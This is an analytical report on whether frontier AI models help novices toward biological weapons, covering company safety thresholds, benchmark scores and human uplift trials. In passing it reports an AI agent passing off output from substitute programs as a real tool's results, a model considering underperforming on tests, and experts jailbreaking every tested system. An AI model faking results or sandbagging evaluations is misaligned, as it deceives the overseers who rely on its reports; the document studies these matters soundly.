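Amodei's forecast window opened in July 2025. By then Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing long reports on their models' performance in biology, with scores, comparisons with experts and a decision about safeguards. In most of the tests, the companies or their contractors asked a model questions and marked its answers, but nobody tried to use the answers. They usually tested "helpful-only" versions, trained not to refuse, which fits Amodei's written forecast because it concerned models without guardrails.

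### What ASL-3 and High mean

OpenAI and Anthropic have each named a level of ability in biology at which they will add safeguards, and both define it by the help a model can give people who are not specialists. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) summarizes OpenAI's level, High, as meaningful help to a novice in creating severe biological harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 places a model at the company's level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage.

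AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of safeguards that Anthropic applies to a model that may be capable enough to need them. Calling Claude Opus 4 an ASL-3 model therefore describes how it is protected, and only indirectly what it can do.

Anthropic described the safeguards in May 2025. Automatic filters called classifiers read users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of harmful material. They are meant to stop extended help with a weapon, and all-purpose tricks for extracting it, but not single facts that anyone can look up. More than 100 security controls protect the model's parameters from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the very large file of parameters. Anthropic designed the controls mainly against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

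Both companies' definitions cover much more than knowledge, and Anthropic's includes an attack. No set of questions can show whether a novice could make and use a weapon, so a company has to infer this from the scores. It can conclude that a model has reached the threshold, or only that it cannot rule this out.

A company can sensibly treat a model as dangerous while believing that it very probably isn't. Suppose that adding unnecessary safeguards would do the company 1 unit of harm, in engineering time and annoyed customers, and that releasing a dangerous model without them would do 50. The company should then add the safeguards whenever it thinks the model has more than about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Such a decision is a precaution and doesn't by itself confirm Amodei's forecast.

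| Date | Model | The company's judgement on biology |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Below the threshold, but getting closer |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards added; need for them "not yet determined" |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version | The same |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1; not at CB-2, the next level, but "near the border" |
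| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as CB-1 |

In none of these cases did the company announce that it had shown a model to be over the line for helping novices.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic judged that its models could not reliably guide a malicious novice, but it had already begun preparing the stricter safeguards. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need them, but the company expected that a model might need them soon.

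Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The company wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them, and that it might relax them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. It presented the decision as proactive, but by its own account, its policy required the stricter standard for any model it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. If Anthropic could not say which side of the threshold Opus 4 was on, it had less choice than the announcement suggests.

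Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2, its ordinary standard. According to figures Clark gave Congress the next month, Sonnet 4 had far outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the company's pathogen tests, so a high score was evidently not enough to trigger the stricter safeguards. Anthropic seems to have given more weight to trials with people, in which Opus 4 in particular helped the participants.

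OpenAI made a similar decision eight weeks after Anthropic. On 17 July 2025, just under two years after Amodei's testimony, it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run software to complete a task. OpenAI treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, and Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that no earlier launch had received that rating. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

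OpenAI compared the agent with earlier models and with people on several sets of questions. Few readers would have expected a new rating from the scores alone.

| Test | ChatGPT agent against earlier models | Models against people |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that have gone wrong, some with images | No better | All above the human average of 40 per cent, even GPT-4o |
| 108 written questions about faulty laboratory protocols | Best score | All below the median expert (42 per cent) |
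| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Some gain from browsing | All above 63 per cent, which beats four in five PhD experts, but none above the experts' consensus of 80 per cent |

Whether a model beats experts on the protocol test can depend on how thoroughly the tester removes cases in which the model found the answer online. OpenAI had earlier reported that its o3 model scored 43 per cent with web browsing, just above the median expert. After OpenAI made further efforts to remove such cases, o3 fell below the median.

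SecureBio, the non-profit that helped test OpenAI's open-weight models, also examined the agent and found it roughly as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that required collecting information from many sources. On ten very hard questions that relied on searching the literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the two were equally good, the agent would get four or more right by chance about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which would make almost any other model look better by comparison. The advantage is plausible, but ten questions are too few to establish it.

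While SecureBio was running two sets of questions, the product seemed to change. The agent began answering after about fifteen seconds of thought instead of a long search, and its scores fell below o3's. In another task, the agent failed to install a biological design tool, wrote substitute programs, and presented their output as the real tool's results. A novice probably would not catch this, though an expert might.

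The seven outside experts who tried the agent for OpenAI thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a partly trained person back by months.

OpenAI justified the High rating by looking at several releases together. It judged that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and argued that a series of increases, each minor in isolation, could bring a model to that level. Comparing each new model only with the last one could miss such gradual increases. But this approach also made the rating depend as much on OpenAI's assessment of its earlier models as on anything new in July.

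An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards, though he could not say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI said almost the same thing about the reasoning version of GPT-5 the following month. In *Risky Business*, specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommended OpenAI's willingness to act without definitive evidence as an example for other developers.

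### The Virology Capabilities Test

Outsiders can compare companies most easily on the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. It consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover skills that could be used for good or harm but leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a newer model, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. A developer that uses only the 107 text questions, as Beam's did, leaves out much of the work scientists do by eye.

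For comparison, virologists answered questions within their own specialities. They averaged 22.1 per cent. Anthropic counts any model that matches this as showing notable ability, and reported these scores in June 2026:

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47 per cent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57 per cent |
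| Claude Mythos 5 | 56 per cent |

Claude had outscored the virologists by March 2025, before the forecast window opened. Anthropic's September 2025 post on biological risk stressed that the comparison was with specialists "on their own turf", so the model's lead was not just a result of having read more widely. This is strong evidence that models know a great deal of practical virology, and much better evidence than the senators had in 2023.

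The comparison is weaker evidence of how the two would perform at work. Virologists who average 22 per cent on such questions still run successful laboratories, because they can repeat an experiment, look at the result and ask a colleague. If a model is right 56 per cent of the time, a user who accepted its first answer to six questions this hard would get all six right only about 3 per cent of the time, though most steps of a real project would be easier.

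Scores that look like VCT results may not be comparable with them. OpenAI's 350 virology questions also came from SecureBio, but people averaged 40 per cent on them, almost twice the VCT average, so the questions, the people tested or the marking must differ.

### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards on its strongest models, but it became harder to judge whether a model should stay at that level. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews model releases in detail, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5* that keeping that model at ASL-3 had been "a non-trivial decision".

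By June 2026 Anthropic was treating the model underlying both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as having CB-1 abilities. It offered Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with extra filters on biology and computer security. Anthropic said it would assume CB-1 abilities "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", given the model's general strength and the results for its predecessors. This was a change from March 2025, when it had judged from its evidence that Claude fell short.

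The automated tests were only part of the case, and their results were mixed.

| Test | Anthropic's mark for concern | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| VCT | 0.221 or more | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' screening | Success for all 10 target pathogens | Success for 2 |

On the first long task, Mythos 5 did worse than two older models, which had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic examined the answers and found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter ones and skipped small steps that earned marks, so it did not regard the drop as a real loss of ability. This explanation is reasonable, though Anthropic had never needed to explain away a high score, and it implies that the older models earned some of their marks by writing at length.

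Anthropic gave more weight to specialists who put questions to the model. They said it sped up expert work in many subjects, and two biologists rated it as good as or better than a knowledgeable specialist. The specialists also reported that it made outright errors that could ruin a project if nobody caught them, recovered poorly when they pointed errors out, and wrote protocols that stayed superficial until an expert refined them. Amodei had forecast a model that could supply "all the missing pieces". Thirty-five months after he testified, reviewers of Anthropic's strongest model found that an expert still had to check the pieces and fill in some of them.

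A model reaches CB-2, the higher threshold, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Few people would ever be in such a team, whereas Amodei had warned that many more people would gain the means to attack, so CB-1 matches his forecast better.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Some of the evidence came from two tests it ran with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs harmless viruses to carry gene therapies. In the first, Mythos 5 had about two hours to study measurements of RNA sequences, predict the properties of others and design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American labor market for such skills. The model's average design score was higher than those of three-quarters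 of the people, and its predictions were better than those of nine-tenths. In the second test, the model predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly, and did better than earlier Claude models even when Anthropic supplied misleading training data.

These tests come close to what Titus wanted in 2023, when he asked how well AI could generate new sequences. Dyno's data were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic calls the tests "necessary but insufficient" as indicators, since designing a short sequence to specification is a small part of designing an organism. Anthropic could not make the model's biological designs from other exercises, so it could not check whether they would work.

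As evidence that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic cited its weakness at producing original ideas and its poor strategic judgement, such as carrying out a plan even after noticing a flaw. Still, the company thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve the team's chances of success.

That last finding makes the wording of the threshold important. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 under version 3.3 of its policy. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, the previous version described help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the new text a clarification. If ConductAtlas has summarised the old wording correctly, Mythos 5 would have been much less likely to stay below that threshold, since a model that materially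 helps well-funded experts would presumably help experts with less money too. Making a vague threshold more precise is not improper, but Anthropic did so when its models were close to it, and a reader who sees only "CB-2 not crossed" would not know that the threshold had changed.

Anthropic acted on its doubts by giving Fable 5 filters that pass advanced biology requests to an older, weaker model. It planned to let vetted researchers use the full Fable 5. The filters inconvenience ordinary biologists, and Anthropic admitted that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. It rated the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of weapon as low, but higher than for any previous model. It also wrote that a determined state could have "a significant chance" of obtaining the unprotected abilities, for example by stealing the parameters. Fable 5 therefore had the kind of guardrails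 Amodei had asked for, which protected against most people but not reliably against the most capable attackers.

The later reports of 2026 follow the same pattern. On 30 June Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model, gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it noted its uncertainty. On 24 July, one day short of three years after Amodei's testimony, it treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. By September it was also treating Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1, so a precaution taken for one top model in May 2025 had become normal for a cheaper one.

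### What a question-and-answer test can measure

Critics object that these tests measure the wrong thing and have become too easy for current models. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Gary Ackerman and colleagues, who design such tests at two consultancies, lists several faults. The tests treat each question separately, although a weapons project is a chain of connected steps. They also ignore differences between attackers and neglect the non-biological parts of a plot. Above all, testers check whether an answer is right, but almost never whether the same person could have found it with ordinary search tools. The paper proposes using only questions that such tools cannot answer. That would bring a test closer to measuring uplift, though it would still not show what a person could do with the answer.

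A test also stops being informative once models do well on it, which testers call saturation. Anthropic's threshold for concern on the VCT was the virologists' average. Claude had been above that for over a year, so every new model would now pass it, even though no Claude model listed in June 2026 was near full marks. Small differences in score also mean little, because with 279 questions, chance alone can shift a score of 56 per cent by about 6 points either way. Mythos 5 scored a point less than Mythos Preview, but the outside specialists who tested both thought Mythos 5 was more capable.

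In OpenAI's results, GPT-4o beat the human average on the 350 virology questions, though OpenAI had rated the model low risk in biology in 2024. Unless that rating was badly wrong, beating the average cannot by itself be a sign of serious danger.

Answering a test question is also different from solving a problem in a laboratory. Whoever writes a multiple-choice question has already noticed that something went wrong, picked out the relevant facts and listed the right answer among some wrong ones. A novice at the bench has to notice the problem and pick out the facts alone, with no list of answers to choose from. Images make the VCT more realistic, but they were taken by someone who knew what to photograph.

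The developers accept much of this. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it ran trials with people because assessing the danger took more than knowing how well a model "performs on a quiz". In the 2026 system card, it made much the same argument as sceptics such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. It wrote that AI usually does less well in real settings than on tidy, measurable tasks, so it gave impressive test results less weight. It also doubted that models would perform as well for users without scientific expertise and experience of getting good answers from AI.

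A test score can be too high because the model looked the answer up, but it can also be too low. OpenAI called its own results a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or more time might bring out abilities that the testers missed. Models may also hold back during tests. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on harmful tasks, though the company thought the effect on its conclusions was small.

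The best defence of the tests is that they could rule danger out. A model that cannot answer basic questions about handling a virus will not guide a beginner through a project, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. While models scored badly, the companies could declare them safe after a quick set of questions, but they could no longer do so once models outscored the experts. Losing this reassurance, more than finding new evidence of harm, is probably the main reason Anthropic and OpenAI both moved from "below the threshold" to "cannot rule it out" within a few weeks of each other.

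### The forecaster as examiner

Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known forecast. Anthropic then defined the threshold closest to that forecast, chose the tests, ran most of them itself and decided what the results meant. It also sometimes relied on outsiders' assessments of their own work. For example, the specialists who drew up catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5 also graded them, and judged the scenarios largely feasible.

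It isn't clear whether a finding of danger would help or hurt Anthropic overall. It would support what Amodei told the Senate and the company's case for regulation, but it would also oblige Anthropic to pay for safeguards, block some paying customers and explain to everyone else why the product was safe to sell. The system card doesn't read like an attempt to make the model look as dangerous as possible, since Anthropic lists many of the model's failures in it and admits that the evidence on CB-1 was uncertain.

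OpenAI's decision offers some outside support. OpenAI had not made Amodei's forecast and competes with Anthropic for customers, yet it reached much the same position in the same summer. But the two companies' evidence overlapped. Both used SecureBio's virology questions, and both hired Signature Science, a national security contractor, to help design or run tests. If SecureBio's questions overstate how much a model can help a novice, both companies' assessments would err in the same direction.

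Outsiders can check more than they could in 2023, including the finding that Claude answers more than twice as many VCT questions correctly as a virologist does. But they cannot check how Anthropic gets from that score to CB-1, because it now places its strongest models in CB-1 by default. No result on Anthropic's question sets seems likely to change that, so those models would probably get the same label whether or not Amodei was right about novices.

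## Experiments with people, and attempted attacks

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have measured uplift directly, by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Most of their experiments tested written plans and instructions. In the largest laboratory trial, the non-profit Active Site tested whether AI models helped novices with the practical work.

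### OpenAI's experts and students

For its January 2024 study, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five research tasks, written by Gryphon Scientific, that together covered a weapons project from the first idea to the release of an agent. Specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

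With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Their completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because OpenAI gave them, but not the students, a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

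The gain in completeness may not reflect better knowledge either. OpenAI pointed out that chatbots write long answers and that people who find a detail online do not always copy it down.

OpenAI also looked at the participants' searches and saw that they had found papers with detailed instructions, even for quite dangerous agents, more easily than it expected. A chatbot adds less when people can already find such information easily. Zuckerberg had made much the same argument about Llama 2 four months earlier, though OpenAI's participants all had some training in biology and would have known what to look for.

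Most participants finished all five tasks in about three hours, so the study is weak evidence of what an attacker could do in months. GPT-4 also had no access to tools such as web browsing. Walsh, who had criticised RAND for claiming too much from a test of planning, thought OpenAI's summary, "at most a mild uplift", might also be an overstatement.

### Anthropic's planning trials

The novice study that Anthropic described in March 2025 was a set of small experiments, some with its own employees and some with contractors from Sepal AI. Each participant wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The contractors used preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including one trained not to refuse. The employees used another preview or the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic wrote that the groups with a model "seemed to outperform" those with only the internet, and this tentative wording is appropriate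 for such small samples. Employees of an AI company are also unusually good at using its product, so they represent ordinary novices poorly.

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 mattered more, because its result contributed to the decision to add ASL-3 safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, summarised the design. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write their plans. Some groups had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no comparable trial for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta or three other developers, so it evidently did not count OpenAI's study of GPT-4.

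According to *Claude 4*, a set of online notes on the model, the internet-only group scored 25 per cent on average and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, each plus or minus 13 points, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would be an acceptable risk, and it judged the result uncomfortably close to that limit.

The data were too sparse to show whether the ratio was above or below 2.8. If the 13 points are the usual 95 per cent margin around each average, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. The trial is still good evidence that Opus 4 improved people's plans, and adding the safeguards was a reasonable response to the uncertainty.

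A limit expressed as a ratio also depends heavily on the baseline. When people without a model score 25 per cent, those with one must score 70 per cent to reach the limit of 2.8 times. If the first group had scored 40 per cent, even perfect plans from the second would have given an uplift of only 2.5 times, so no model could have exceeded the limit.

Anthropic later added that plans written with the Claude 4 models contained substantially fewer critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to make the project fail. The number of critical failures is a better guide to danger than the average score, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain one such mistake.

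In Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, by contrast, Claude made no visible difference. Eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many people thought, though it stressed that the procedures were simple.

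Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a similar pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked employees who had never worked in a laboratory to make bacteria produce a harmless protein fragment, some with an AI reasoning model and some with the internet alone. The pilot had at most ten participants, too few to detect any but a very large effect.

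### The British institute's protocols

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, contains the strongest result on written work from an organisation that doesn't sell AI models. Non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory, with help from leading AI models or with the internet alone. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The institute had scientists carry out some of the instructions that AI models produced, to check that its marking scheme separated instructions that would work from those that wouldn't.

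Odds are the number of successes for each failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 does not multiply the number of successes by 4.7. If 10 per cent of the internet group wrote feasible instructions, the figure implies that about 34 per cent did with a model. If 50 per cent did, it implies about 82 per cent. The institute did not publish the percentage for either group or the number of participants. Readers can be fairly sure that the models helped, but cannot tell whether they made a rare achievement common.

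The institute published less on laboratory work. It reported that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rate for people without a model. The link with heavier use could also arise because persistent people both ask more questions and finish more tasks.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

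Active Site's trial is the best evidence so far on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Shen Zhou Hong and 11 colleagues report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

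An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters companies use to block dangerous biology. They included two that their makers would not declare safe: Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had just introduced ASL-3 safeguards, and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, whose reasoning version OpenAI was treating as High.

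The participants worked alone on five tasks. Three of them, which the researchers called the core sequence, stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included things they did not need, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them.

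Sentinel Bio, a charity that works to prevent pandemics, and the Frontier Model Forum funded the trial, and Anthropic co-sponsored it through the Forum. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers publicly registered their main measure before participants began work. AI companies therefore helped fund the trial but had little opportunity to influence the result.

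### Four successes against five

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

Four people in the AI group finished, against five in the other group. One participant's bad week could account for that difference, so it does not show that AI made people worse. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better.

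Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. Fewer people finished than they expected, and at the rates they saw, a model that doubled the odds of success would have produced a statistically significant result only about a third of the time.

The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, assuming that AI's effects on different tasks are related and that some people are better than others at all of them. This lets results from tasks that many people completed inform the estimates for tasks that few completed.

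| What the researchers estimated | Success with AI divided by success without | 95 per cent interval | Chance that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Not calculated |
| All three core tasks, from the combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78 per cent |
| A typical task of this kind, from the combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86 per cent |

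(That two of the intervals end at 2.62 is a coincidence.)

People usually quote the last figure, an uplift of about 1.4 times. If 20 in 100 novices would complete a typical task with the internet, the best guess is that 28 would with AI added. But the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, or from about 15 in 100 to about 52. It includes values below 1 and values far above 1, so the experiment neither shows uplift nor, for practical purposes, rules it out.

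The combined estimate is also weaker evidence than the main result in one respect, because the researchers decided on it after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished. They reported similar overall estimates from other versions of the model, which is reassuring, but all of them rely on the same 153 people.

A decisive trial would have to be much larger. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed with the internet alone, and AI multiplies that rate by 1.4, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

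The trial does count against large effects. If the models had let 27 per cent of novices finish, as the typical forecaster had expected, far more than four of the 77 people would almost certainly have succeeded. Claims that the models of mid-2025 let ordinary beginners do this work routinely were wrong, at least for people with eight weeks and little training in how to use them.

### What the models helped with

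AI helped most with growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80 per cent against 63, and was statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. However, the researchers compared several tasks, so one such gap could be due to chance.

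They also broke the later tasks down into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. (Active Site's short summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives 16 of 17, presumably because it counts the steps differently.) The same people pass through one step after another, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead, and 21 out of 22 is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses would be. Still, AI seems to have helped people get started and get further before they failed.

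The models were weak at helping people assemble DNA. They often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner but chose the right ones no more often. In its own tests, the UK institute similarly found that models could look up the right pieces of DNA but struggled to put them together in the right order.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them. People who used the models heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used them lightly, but the UK institute reported the opposite from its own studies.

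The trial gives some support to both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. More than half the people with only the internet taught themselves to grow human cells, a skill that scientists usually learn from a colleague and that the researchers had expected to be harder. That supports Brent and McKelvey. But, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted, only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even though the researchers had provided the laboratory, bought the materials and simplified some of the work.

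### Why plans and laboratory work disagree

In the same month that Hong and colleagues published, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The participants worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer. Experts with only the internet also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

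The two results are compatible because a model can produce a written answer without a person. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than novices who used them. In a laboratory, a model can only give advice, and a person has to understand it, carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong.

Anthropic and Active Site also measured success differently. Anthropic's graders gave partial credit, so a plan with serious mistakes could score 63 per cent, while Active Site counted only people who completed everything. Suppose AI raises the share of novices with a sound plan from 30 to 70 per cent, but only one in ten people with a sound plan has the skill to carry it out. The share who succeed would then rise from 3 to 7 per cent. In a trial with 76 people in each group, that is about two successes against five, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

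Laboratory work can also show novices that their plan is wrong. If their cells die, they can look for the reason, with or without AI. Someone who only writes a plan gets no such feedback, so a mistake that a model would have prevented stays in the plan and lowers its score. Planning studies may therefore exaggerate the lasting advantage of having a model, though a real attacker who cannot safely test each step would also get less feedback than Active Site's participants did.

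Some of the gap may come from how people used the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a model should be better at explaining a failed experiment if it can see it. The participants had four hours of AI training and could not use AI outside their sessions. A determined attacker might become much more skilled at using it, but would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials, which Active Site supplied to the participants.

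### From one generation of models to the next

One of the trial's senior researchers discussed its lessons in a post for METR (2026), the non-profit that had tested o1-preview. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies typically release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so a trial on this scale could not inform the release decision. The researcher proposes running one about every six months to check whether the quicker question sets still measure what people think they measure. Money is apparently not the main obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the well-known sets of biology questions cost, and adding another model is cheap once the participants are in place.

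If a weak model fails to help people in an experiment, that is little evidence that a stronger one will fail too, particularly when the weak model failed at something developers are improving, such as working with DNA sequences. A finding that a model does help people is more likely to hold for later models, because a more capable model is unlikely to help less unless its maker adds stricter safeguards.

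The figure most likely to last is the success rate without AI. About 7 per cent of these novices completed the core sequence with the internet alone, and experts had disagreed widely about that number. Researchers can use it to plan how many people to recruit for a later trial, and lawmakers can use it to judge what a given uplift would mean.

For the Forecasting Research Institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result before it was known. Their paper, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, showed how far off the experts had been.

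| Who made the forecast | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8 per cent | 16 per cent |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Actual result | 6.6 per cent | 5.2 per cent |

The people who knew most about viruses were the least accurate. The groups were small, so this could be partly luck, but specialists may well forget how hard their work is for a beginner. Much of the private evidence in the warnings to Congress consisted of specialists' judgements of how useful a model would be to someone else.

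After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a repeat, or any other laboratory trial with a model released that year.

Planning trials with newer models mostly involve experts. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that biologists with doctorates did almost twice as well on a virology exercise with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the model's system card, protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model about two months older. The newer model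 was clearly more helpful, but a plan with four critical failures would still not work, and the exercise again tested only written plans.

MCNAIR, an outside reviewer that examined Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, urged the company to expand its tests with people and to bring in third parties. The largest gap is in laboratory trials with trained scientists, whom AI may help more than it helps novices.

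### Attempted attacks

Researchers give trial participants models without safeguards, but people who want to misuse a model have to get round its safeguards or find an open-weight model. The UK institute's specialists defeated the safeguards of every system they tested. With one model, an expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse. With another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new technique. The institute thought a novice would need far longer. Safeguards therefore seem to be improving, at least at the companies that invest in them, but they only delay a capable attacker.

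The best-documented cases of real offenders using chatbots involve explosives. In January 2025 Las Vegas police said that the soldier responsible for an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel had used ChatGPT while planning it. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts. That June the FBI said that the man who had bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had researched explosives with an AI chat program. Violent people do consult chatbots, but these cases don't show uplift, since bomb-makers found such information long before chatbots existed, and neither the police nor the FBI established that the attacks would have failed without a chatbot.

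Biological cases need the same care. The teenager who murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024 later pleaded guilty to producing the toxin ricin, which he did not use in the attack, and to possessing an al-Qaeda training manual. If detectives had also found that he had asked a chatbot about poisons, newspapers would probably have blamed the chatbot for the ricin, whether or not he could have found the same information elsewhere.

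No official seems to have said publicly, by early October 2026, that a chatbot had been decisive in a biological plot. Anthropic's post of September 2025, written to persuade sceptics of the danger, cites no such case either. Anthropic expects terrorist groups to adopt AI because they were quick to adopt encrypted messaging, cryptocurrency and social media.

The public record may be incomplete. Companies monitor how people use their models and may report a suspect to the police without announcing it. Alstott told the Senate that the classified record contained near misses, though he was not talking about AI.

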